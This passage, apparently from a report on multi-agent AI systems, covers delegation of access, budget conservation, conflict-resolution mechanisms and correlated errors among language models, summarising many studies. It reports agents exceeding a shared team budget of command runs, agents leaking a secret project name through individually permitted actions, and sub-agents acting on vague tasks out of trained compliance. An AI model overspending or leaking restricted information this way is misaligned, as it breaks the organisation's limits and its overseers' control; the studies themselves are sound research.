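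### Adding agents to the access rules a company already has

Most companies already have rules about who may open which document, and few would want to rewrite them for agents. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, therefore add delegation on top of the existing rules. They distinguish six types:

- full delegation, in which the agent may do whatever the delegator may do;
- scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources;
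- conditional delegation, which holds only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company network;
- depth-bounded delegation, which the agent may pass on only a set number of times;
- temporal delegation, which starts or ends at a set time;
- group delegation, which several people must approve.

The types can be combined. The helper's grant in the chain above is scoped, temporal and depth-bounded at once.

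Ibrahim and Li write permissions as relationships, which can also express role-based rules and many condition-based rules. For example, Alice may read a file because she is a viewer of the folder that contains it. The overlay keeps these rules unchanged and adds one way for agents to gain access. An agent may read the file if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may read the file, and if the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the file belongs to. If Alice delegates to an agent for an hour, its access ends after that hour, or earlier if someone removes the session.

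Ibrahim and Li prove that people's own access stays unchanged, and that no agent gets access without an authorized person, a valid chain and a valid session. Both results depend on technical conditions, such as keeping agents and people as separate types in the rules.

This is weaker than attenuation, because it limits an agent to the authority of the person at the top of the chain rather than that of the agent directly above it. Suppose Alice may read files in two departments, and her planning agent has a session in only one of them. If the planning agent delegates to a sub-agent with a session in the other, the sub-agent can read files that the planning agent can't. Ibrahim and Li leave it to the policy writer to narrow authority at each delegation, and list a formal treatment of this as future work.

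The proof also doesn't require the agent to be currently working for the person at the top. If Alice and Bob have both delegated to the same agent, it could open Alice's file while doing a task for Bob and still pass the check. This is the confused deputy problem again, so a company that uses the overlay would be safer giving each person a separate agent.

The extra checks usually add little time. Ibrahim and Li ran them on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive, with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, and on Slack, with up to 1,200 users and about 387,000 relationships. With the overlay, the median check time rose by at most about a third and stayed below 7 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled in the largest cases, so a minority of checks must have been much slower. The median time to record a new delegation was between 4.5 and 9.4 milliseconds. Ibrahim and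 Li measured these speeds on one computer and didn't test whether the overlay stops language-model agents from misusing their access.

### How much authority to pass on

Attenuation limits how much authority an agent can pass on, but the delegator still has to choose how much to grant within that limit. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, bases this choice on the task, particularly on whether its effects can be undone. An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but for high-stakes work it should get permission only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. If a reversible task fails, the system may automatically hand it to another agent, but if a critical, irreversible task fails, the system should stop or turn to a human.

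For a purchasing agent, this suggests limiting how much money the company could lose on an order, rather than the order's price. If the company will accept a loss of $430 per mistake, the agent may order $2,150 worth of chairs from a supplier that charges a 20 per cent cancellation fee, but only $430 worth of printed mugs that nobody will take back.

One idea from research on human organisations, the authority gradient, explains why a correct grant of authority can still go wrong. The term comes from aviation and means a large gap in rank, experience or ability between two people who have to work together. The senior person overestimates what the junior one knows and leaves things out of the instructions, while the junior one hesitates to object. Similarly, a coordinator running on a stronger model might give a weaker sub-agent too vague a task, and the sub-agent might attempt it anyway because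 its training favours compliance.

The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. For current AI agents, it includes nearly everything that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass unchallenged through every agent in a long chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that agents learn to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and question the delegator or ask a human to confirm.

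The advice is to use steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, but a steep gradient also keeps subordinates from speaking up, and objections matter most when nobody can undo the action. Strictly limiting the sub-agent and giving it an explicit duty to object would avoid this conflict, but that is a different design from a steep gradient.

For long chains of delegation, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero add "liability firebreaks". These are set points where an agent must either accept full liability for what happens further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal to renew its authority. Since an agent has nothing to lose, the first option makes sense only if a company would bear the liability.

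All of this is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. The studies it cites on authority gradients concern helicopter crews and medical staff. It also sketches extensions to existing protocols and delegation tokens based on macaroons, and describes both as illustrations.

### Valid grants that add up to too much

Attenuation checks each sub-agent's authority against its delegator's, not against the other sub-agents'. Suppose a coordinator with $10,000 grants $6,000 to each of two sourcing agents. Both grants pass every check in the chain, because $6,000 is less than $10,000. One agent then buys desks for $5,800 and the other buys monitors for $5,500. Each stayed within its limit, but together they spent $11,300, which is $1,300 more than the coordinator had.

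Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, trace the problem to the difference between access and money. Any number of agents can share permission to read a file, but only one can spend the last dollar. The missing condition appears in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026). An agent's own spending plus the budgets of all its sub-agents must not exceed the agent's budget:

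own spending + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B(parent).

If this holds for every agent in the tree and each agent keeps to its own budget, total spending can't exceed the budget at the top. In the example, the left side is 0 + $6,000 + $6,000 = $12,000, so the second grant should fail.

Reserving the money enforces the condition automatically. When the coordinator grants the first agent $6,000, the harness deducts it from the coordinator's balance, leaving $4,000. The coordinator then cannot grant another $6,000, and has to offer $4,000 or take some money back from the first agent. *Concordat* (2026), a system for running agents, splits budgets this way, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A coordinator with $10,000 could have granted a sub-agent minus $1,000 and ended up with $11,000.

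Reservation can leave money idle. The first agent may need only $3,000 of its $6,000 while the second is $1,000 short. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back 10 to 15 per cent at the start and returning whatever an agent hasn't used to a common pool when it finishes. Alternatively, all the agents can share a single ledger, which leaves no money idle but makes every purchase wait for the ledger.

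Telling agents how much of a shared budget is left isn't enough to keep them within it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of three agents a task with a limit of 20 command runs for the whole team. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times the budget. When the agents could see the current total, they still exceeded the limit in four trials out of five. When the harness refused the 21st run, they never exceeded it. Five trials of one task is a small test, but the result makes sense, since nothing made the agents act on the count they were shown.

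Even a reservation can fail if the harness releases it too early. Zhu and Wang describe such a case, adapted here to the office's $10,000 budget. The first agent holds $6,000 and the second holds $4,000, which it spends. The first agent sends a $6,000 order, but the supplier's confirmation gets lost. After a while, the harness treats the order as failed and returns the $6,000 to the coordinator. The coordinator gives the money to the second agent, which spends it. Then the original order goes through, bringing the office's total spending to $16,000.

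In Zhu and Wang's protocol, money for an uncertain order stays reserved until there is proof of what happened or the system permanently writes it off. The reservation never expires. This protects the budget, but a supplier that doesn't answer can keep $6,000 reserved indefinitely. The protocol passed model checking and experiments with deliberate crashes, but Zhu and Wang haven't tried it with working agents.

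### Permitted actions that break a rule together

Budgets are the easy case, because a harness can add up dollars. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies combinations of actions that break a rule in ways that adding up can't detect. In its main example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. The department's agent records a bug fix for Titan in an internal log, which it is allowed to do. A marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and mentions the Titan fix in an email to customers. It is allowed to email customers and doesn't know that the name is secret. Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation, meaning that each action passes a check against what the acting agent's department knows, but the sequence breaks a rule of the organisation.

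A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help. Heng proves that an agent can guarantee a valid action only if some action is valid in every situation that looks the same to it. In one experiment, a model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. When Heng hid the event, the model solved 12 to 17 tasks, even with more reasoning or a majority vote, which is roughly what guessing among three answers would give. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

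Wu and Gong built 200 scenarios with 17 agents in seven areas of a company. Of the scenarios, 160 had a violation and 40 were legitimate ones included for comparison. Each agent knew only its own area's policies. All eight models they tested, which were available in April 2026, committed violations. The reported rates ranged from 13.8 per cent of the risky cases for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

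The exact rates are doubtful because Wu and Gong's breakdown by type of violation doesn't match their reported totals. For Claude Opus 4.6, the breakdown gives six violations in 160, or about 4 per cent. For GPT-4.1, it gives about 19 per cent, against a reported total of 40.6 per cent. Both sets of figures still show violations by every model.

Many of the scenarios are also easier to detect than the definition implies. A model that judged one action at a time, with no information from other departments, caught 74 per cent of the violations, so most of them must have looked suspicious on their own. It caught none of the side-channel cases, in which agents combine harmless facts to infer a secret, and these cases are the closest to what the definition describes.

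Wu and Gong's remedy attaches the restriction to the information instead of the agent. The log entry about Titan carries a label that stays with the text when an agent summarises or rewords it. If an agent combines two sources, the result carries the labels of both, so restrictions can accumulate but never disappear. Before the marketing agent's email goes out, software queries the research department's system on whether this material may go to outsiders, and the system returns only a yes or a no. With this check, the violation rates of all eight models fell to between 3.1 and 6.2 per cent.

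Wu and Gong's accuracy figures imply that the check also blocked roughly a quarter of the 40 legitimate scenarios, which would be hard to tolerate in an office. It works only if someone has recorded the restriction. If the research staff all know that Titan is secret but nobody has entered that in the system, the check won't stop the email.

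## Who prevails when agents want incompatible things?

Agents that stay within their authority can still clash. When the coordinator reserved $2,150 for the chairs, the $1,900 monitors had to wait, for no better reason than that the chairs came first. A conflict is a state in which the decisions, goals or claims of two or more agents cannot all stand. Conflicts over what to do arise in four ways:

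- Two agents need the same resource. The chairs and the monitors both need money from the remaining $3,800.
- Two agents have opposed goals. The sourcing agents have instructions to find low prices, and the compliance agent has instructions to avoid risky suppliers.
- The instructions contradict each other. On Monday the office manager tells the agents to buy chairs only from the maker of the existing ones, and on Wednesday to take the cheapest offer for everything.
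- Two agents claim the same decision. The coordinator has chosen a supplier, the compliance agent has refused it, and each treats the matter as settled.

A larger budget would end the competition between chairs and monitors, but it wouldn't settle whether a refusal outranks a choice. Designers have seven main mechanisms to choose from, and most systems combine several:

| Mechanism | Rule | What it needs | How it fails |
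|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence | The higher-ranked agent, goal or instruction prevails | A ranking that covers every possible clash | It ignores how much each side loses |
| Single owner | One agent makes every decision about an object | Objects that someone can separate before work starts | The owner becomes a bottleneck, or others act on old information about its object |
| Lock | Whoever takes the object first keeps others out until it has finished | Reliable release of locks | Long waits and deadlock |
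| Auction | The highest bidder gets the resource | Bids that cost the bidder something | Agents with nothing to lose overbid |
| Negotiation with a deadline | Agents exchange offers until they agree or time runs out | Something to trade, and a default | The side that likes the default holds out |
| Arbiter | A third agent decides | Independence and enough information | It delays everyone, or shares the parties' blind spots |
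| Escalation | A higher agent or a human decides | Someone with time and authority | Decisions arrive late or without real thought |

### Precedence, and whether agents can do without it

A precedence rule settles a conflict without discussion. The company can decide once that a compliance refusal prevails over an order, and the harness can enforce it. Contradictory instructions also need rules, and lawyers traditionally prefer a higher authority to a lower one, a later rule to an earlier one, and a specific rule to a general one. These principles can conflict too. Wednesday's instruction to take the cheapest offer is later, but Monday's instruction about chairs is more specific, so the company also has to rank the principles.

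The main weakness of fixed precedence is that it ignores how much each agent would lose by giving way. Suppose two robots both want goal G. Robot 1 is three steps from G and five from another goal, H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. If the lower-numbered robot always wins, robot 1 takes G and the team needs eight steps to reach both goals. If robot 1 gives way, the team needs only five.

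*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested whether agents could find the better way to resolve a conflict without discussing it. Between two and six agents had to reach different goals on a grid. They ranked the goals and exchanged rankings once. Whenever several agents wanted the same goal or square, each independently named the agent that should get it. If they disagreed, they waited one step and chose again. If they still disagreed, the software picked a winner at random.

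Seven small open-weight models each did 500 runs, which produced 8,511 conflicts in all. For comparison, the researchers replayed each run with the same initial rankings but let the lowest-numbered agent win every conflict:

| Model | Agreed in the first round | Average steps, lowest number wins | Average steps, agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
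| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment took 13.17 steps on average. A greedy program with no language model, which sent each agent to its nearest goal and broke ties by number, took 16.11. Every model improved on the index rule on average, but both Llama models did worse than the greedy program. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Qwen's agents nearly always agreed, but their poor initial rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts as Gemma's.

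The agents faced an easy kind of conflict. They were copies of one model, saw the same distances, and shared the goal of finishing early. Their prompts also listed the team's payoff for each choice they could agree on. Agents running a short program could have picked the highest payoff and agreed every time, but Sinishaw and colleagues didn't include that comparison. The experiment supports letting agents decide who gives way when they share a goal for the team. It doesn't cover cases where, for example, a sourcing agent and a compliance agent have opposed goals.

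### Owners and locks

If two agents open the same file, change different parts and save their versions, the later save erases the other agent's changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that agent software should prevent these lost updates with the methods databases use. The simplest method is to give each file a single owner, so that no other agent can save over the owner's work.

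Giving an object a single owner controls only who changes it, and other agents may still rely on an old reading of it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a group of live servers. One agent had to replace a faulty software version wherever it was running, and another had to make a test copy of one of the affected services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the version number before the repair. Neither touched the other's objects and both reported success, but the new copy still ran the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the replacement version.

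A lock can prevent this if agents lock what they read as well as what they change. Databases do so routinely because each operation takes milliseconds, but an agent may think for several minutes while every other agent waits. The usual alternative is optimistic control, in which agents work without locks and the software checks at the end whether anything they read has changed. If it has, the agent starts again, which may waste minutes of paid computing.

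Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on ten tasks in which agents often needed the same objects. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials succeeded. Locks led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and were just 4 per cent faster than running the agents one at a time. Optimistic control was 7 per cent slower than running them one at a time and used 83 per cent more tokens.

Their own system, CoAgent, fixes an order of agents at the start and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then redoes only the steps that depended on the old information. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, used 15 per cent more tokens, and came within 5 per cent of the same correctness. But it requires that every action can be undone by another action. Cancelling the chairs costs $430, and no action can undo a sent email.

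Locking can still be better when conflicts are frequent and model time is expensive. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends that an agent take the lock before reading anything if wasted model work would be worse than a missed contribution.

### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

Suppose each order needs both money from the ledger and a delivery slot at the loading bay. The agent buying chairs locks the ledger and asks for the Thursday slot. The agent buying monitors has already locked that slot and asks for the ledger. Each waits for the other and neither can finish, which is called a deadlock. The company can prevent it by making every agent lock the ledger before the loading bay. An agent waiting for the ledger then can't be holding the bay, so two agents can't block each other this way. A time limit on locks would also end the wait, but releasing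 money too early is dangerous if an order has already gone out.

In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress. If both agents notice the deadlock, release what they hold, wait exactly a minute and try again, they will block each other every minute. Waiting for random lengths of time usually solves this, because one agent will start first. Two copies of the same agent following the same instructions are particularly prone to livelock.

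Starvation happens when the system keeps working but one request never gets its turn. A $300 whiteboard might rank below desks for new employees, and if somebody new joins every week, the office never buys the whiteboard. The usual remedy is to raise a request's rank the longer it waits. In one test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, one agent edited shared material while another reviewed it, and both locking and optimistic control discarded the reviewer's change in every session.

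Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem is the standard test for deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to agents running on five models from 2025. When the agents acted simultaneously without exchanging messages, deadlock occurred in 25 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2, 55 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, 70 per cent with Grok 4.1, 77 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick and 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent of runs.

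These rates overstate how often the agents were permanently stuck. The test counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and nobody can eat, even though an agent could put its fork down on the next turn. Each rate also comes from only 20 or 30 runs. Taking turns eliminated the problem for three models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60 per cent of runs because its agents kept waiting or reaching for forks that others held.

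Simple rules worked well. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding one paragraph that told alternate philosophers to start with opposite forks reduced deadlocks from 90 per cent to zero. Three rounds of messages before each action also eliminated deadlocks, but required four to five times as many calls to the model. A single round only reduced them to 87 per cent. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran these variations mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did worst, so the results don't show how much newer models need such rules.

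### Coding agents that share a codebase

Coding agents provide the most practical evidence, since they often work on the same program at the same time. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that about 79 per cent of agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) overlapped in time with others. When the researchers tried to merge 747 pairs, the changes conflicted in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different kinds.

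*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can avoid such conflicts by themselves. In each of 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could send messages to the other. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four.

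Messages between agents reduced clashes over the same lines of code but didn't significantly increase success. One pair agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. In 50 failures examined by hand, the most common cause was that one agent didn't account for a plan the other had clearly announced.

Even with a newer model, a standard pair of agents did worse than a single agent, but a better-organised pair did not. *Relic* (2026) reports that on 47 of these tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26, a standard pair 13, and a pair using the Relic system 28. This shows that a pair can avoid the penalty for working together, though a lead of two tasks is too small to show that it beats one agent. Stronger models may cope better with larger teams. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning physical tasks, average success fell from 48.8 per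 cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable.

Another approach is to assign files to agents and set the merge order before work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested this with one agent that changed invoice amounts from dollars to cents and another that wrote code to add the invoices up. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all 15 trials without coordination, and all 15 again when the second agent got only a vague warning. With a plan, it succeeded in all 15, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five. But the plan also told the second agent exactly what would change, so the improvement may have come as much from this information as from the assignment of files. The test was also not independent, because Muku built the planner.

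Developers tried several of these mechanisms on much larger projects in early 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how agents at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, first claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. Optimistic control was more robust, but with no agent responsible for the whole project, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems.

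Cursor then separated planners from workers. A planner owns one part of the project and can pass a narrower part to another planner, while workers complete single tasks on their own copies of the code. Hundreds of workers, running mostly on GPT-5.2, wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. An agent that checked and merged all the work became a bottleneck, so the company removed it.

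Cursor also stopped trying to prevent every collision. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring each change to be error-free slowed the whole system, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake and get in each other's way. The company accepted a small, steady number of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, locks worked as long as the work came in separate pieces. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 claimed tasks by writing lock files, and if two claimed the same task, the version-control software forced one to choose another. This worked for hundreds of independent tests. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an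 existing compiler, so that each agent worked on different bugs in the remaining files.

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Yan recommends letting several agents contribute ideas and reviews while only one writes. Yan argues that browsers and compilers have a simple test of success that most software lacks.

These companies all sell AI models or tools, and none reports a controlled comparison. Still, their advice is compatible if the right mechanism depends on how much harm a collision does. Code is easy to test and restore, so Cursor can let agents collide and repair the damage later. The purchasing system can't merge two orders for chairs, so it would be safer if only one agent placed orders.

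### Bidding and bargaining

An auction can take into account how much each request matters. Suppose one agent is buying chairs, another is buying monitors, and both want the Thursday delivery slot. Missing it would cost the office $120 for the chairs and $200 for the monitors. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both agents bid what the slot is worth to them, the monitors get it and the department that ordered them pays $120. If the agent buying chairs had bid $250 instead, it would have won but paid $200 for a slot worth $120 to it.

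So honest bidding is in an agent's interest, provided the payment comes out of money the agent needs for something else. An agent told only to get the chairs by Thursday has no reason not to bid $10,000. A department with a large budget can also outbid a poorer one even when it needs the slot less.

Negotiation works without prices, and each side can keep its reasons private. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues tested it in a simulated power grid with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, 2026). During one evening hour, a cost agent wanted to run the diesel generators at 600 kilowatts and draw 337.5 kilowatts from the batteries. A resilience agent wanted to keep the generators off, to save fuel, and to charge the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts. The midpoint would be 300 kilowatts of diesel power and idle batteries. The agents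 either negotiated directly, negotiated through a mediator agent, or submitted offers to a fixed procedure.

The procedure takes a weighted average of the two offers and repeats this for up to ten rounds. An agent's weight is

distance of its first offer from the previous average ÷ distance of its current offer from that average,

so an agent that moves closer gets more weight. Suppose the cost agent lowers its diesel demand to 300 kilowatts, keeps its battery demand, and the other agent doesn't move. Treating the generators as one device and the batteries as another, the cost agent's distance falls from about 452 to 337.5, and its weight rises from 1 to 1.34. The new average is 172 kilowatts of diesel power and 49 kilowatts from the batteries. By giving way on diesel, the cost agent has gained on batteries, which mattered more to it.

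This requires at least two things to trade. If two agents were only dividing $3,800 between chairs and monitors, the extra weight would exactly cancel the concession, and the average would stay at the midpoint until one of them accepted it.

Over 20 trials of each method, Poudel and colleagues scored the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) for each agent:

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
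|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first offers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation produced the most efficient outcomes but also the most variable ones across trials. In one trial of the fixed procedure, the resilience agent conceded less and less because it would not let the batteries discharge. The ten rounds ended without agreement, and the last weighted average took effect. The trials show that bargaining can find better trades than averaging the agents' positions, but they all used the same hour on the same synthetic grid, so the scores are weak evidence about other conflicts.

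### Why voting has no perfect rule

Agents could also vote. Suppose one agent ranks three suppliers A-B-C, another ranks them B-C-A, and a third ranks them C-A-B. Two of the three agents prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever supplier the company picks, a majority prefers a different one. If the agents vote on two suppliers at a time, with the winner facing the remaining supplier, the order decides the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if it is between B and C.

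The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem goes beyond majority voting. With at least two voters and three options, no way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet these conditions:

- it gives a consistent ranking, whatever the voters' own rankings are;
- if every voter prefers A to B, so does the group;
- whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how the voters rank those two;
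- no single voter's ranking always prevails.

Voting can still be useful despite Arrow's theorem. With only two options, majority voting meets all of the theorem's conditions, and with more it often produces a clear winner. The theorem applies only to rankings, so if the agents can state in dollars what each supplier would cost the company, the coordinator can add these figures up, though it has to trust that they are accurate. Voting on a question of fact is different because the question has a correct answer.

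A company may not need the last condition, that no single agent's ranking always prevails. That condition is meant to be fair to the voters, and agents working for one company are not owed an equal say. The company can use fixed precedence, where one agent's ranking always prevails, and still meet the other three conditions. When agents have different owners, fairness matters because the agents represent people, and those people must agree on which condition to give up. They should also count votes by owner, because otherwise anyone could win by starting more agents.

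### Arbiters, humans and the default

An arbiter can weigh circumstances that a fixed rule leaves out, but it can also delay all the other agents, as Cursor's merging agent did. An arbiter running on the same model as the parties may also overlook the same things they do, as happened with the executive agent in Anthropic's shop. A fresh context may help. Yan reports that a reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each of Devin's pull requests, and works best when it hasn't seen the coding agent's context. But it is easier to verify that a bug is real than that a decision between two goals is fair, so this finding supports arbiters only indirectly.

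Escalation to a human suits conflicts over values or large losses. However, the office manager has time to study only about ten decisions in a hundred, and a supplier's offer may lapse before the manager reads the message. Every escalated conflict therefore needs a deadline and a default outcome that takes effect if nobody decides in time. The default also influences the negotiation before escalation, because an agent that opposes a purchase can simply wait if nothing gets bought without agreement.

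The chair purchase shows how to choose a default. The $2,150 offer will lapse before the compliance check is complete, and the next-best offer is $2,400. If the default is to wait, the company pays $250 more whenever the check would have passed. If the default is to order, it pays a $430 cancellation fee whenever the check fails. If one check in ten fails, waiting costs $225 on average and ordering costs $43. Ordering is cheaper as long as fewer than about 37 per cent of checks fail. If the supplier refused all cancellations and the company lost the full $2,150, that threshold would drop to about 10 per cent. If the check exists to keep out unsafe goods, the company may prefer to wait even if waiting costs more.

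The company can now add rules like these to its decision-right record:

| Conflict | Who prevails | Deadline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two requests need the same money | The request that would cost more to delay; requests move up after each week of waiting | One hour | The older request |
| An order and a compliance refusal | The compliance agent | None; the refusal takes effect at once | The coordinator cancels the order |
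| An offer lapses before the check is complete | The office manager | When the offer lapses | Order if cancelling costs at most $430 and safety is not at issue; otherwise wait |
| Two instructions contradict each other | The higher authority, then the more specific instruction, then the later one | One working day | Buy nothing under either instruction |
| Two agents claim the same decision | The holder named in the record | One working day | Neither agent acts |

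## How do agents that disagree about the facts reach a decision?

Some conflicts are about what is true. Suppose the chair supplier sends a long safety certificate and three agents read it. Two report that the chairs meet the standard, and one reports that they don't. Whether the chairs meet the standard has a correct answer, so the company can judge a method for resolving the disagreement by how often it gives that answer.

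The company can name one decider, such as the compliance agent, whose reading is final whatever the others report. Or it can use an aggregation rule, which combines several reports into one result, for example by taking the majority or the average. With a single decider, it is clear which agent made a mistake, but nothing corrects it. An aggregation rule can correct one agent's mistake if the others don't make the same one.

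Suppose each of the three agents reads certificates correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the agents all misread the same certificates, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the company gains no accuracy by paying for the two extra readings.

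Majority voting can be less accurate than relying on a single agent. If the certificates are so hard that each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent agents is right 35.2 per cent of the time. If one agent is right 95 per cent of the time and the other two 80 per cent, the majority is right 94.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the best agent alone.

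*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Letting one model decide would have been more accurate than a majority vote, but only if whoever chose it already knew which model was best.

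### Shared errors

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that agents err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against a third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

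Some overlap is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. Better models may therefore have less of the independence that voting needs. In the more recent Colombian test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

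These figures cover only questions that models got wrong, so they don't show how often a vote fails. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that if all the models are wrong on the same share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. The share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3 per cent.

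Comparing models in pairs can't show how accurate their majority vote will be. For example, three agents might each misread two of four certificates, A to D, with every pair sharing exactly one mistake. If all three misread A and each also misreads a different one of the others, the majority is right on three certificates. But if nobody misreads A and a different pair misreads each of B, C and D, the majority is right only on A.

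Choosing the right model for each question would avoid voting, but that is also hard. On one mix of questions, Chen found that the best of 15 models scored 92.3 per cent, and a perfect choice of model for every question would have scored 96.7 per cent. Four programs that tried to make this choice gained almost nothing. One, itself a language model, picked the same top model every time.

A company might hope to escape shared errors by having a model from one developer check a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

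p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20 per cent of false claims, both accept 4 per cent when their errors are independent and 8.8 per cent when the correlation is 0.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.3 but using checkers that accept only 15 per cent of false claims reduces it to 6.1 per cent, so in this case better checkers help more than more varied ones.

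Their tests of 15 open-weight models support the same conclusion. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

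Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The company can ask two agents whether the certificate is still valid on the delivery date and, separately, whether it has expired by then. If both agents answer yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. If both agents get both answers wrong, the test misses their shared error.

### Agents that read each other's answers

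Errors also spread when agents see what the others have written. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a model in which an agent has a separate chance of adopting an error from each colleague that repeats it. If each chance is 30 per cent, three colleagues bring the overall chance to 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 per cent. But the repetition adds no evidence if all three copied the error from the same source. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which make other agents more likely to defer.

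Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested whether discussion is worth having by comparing five ways of distributing authority on 100 prediction markets, where people bet on whether an event will happen. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

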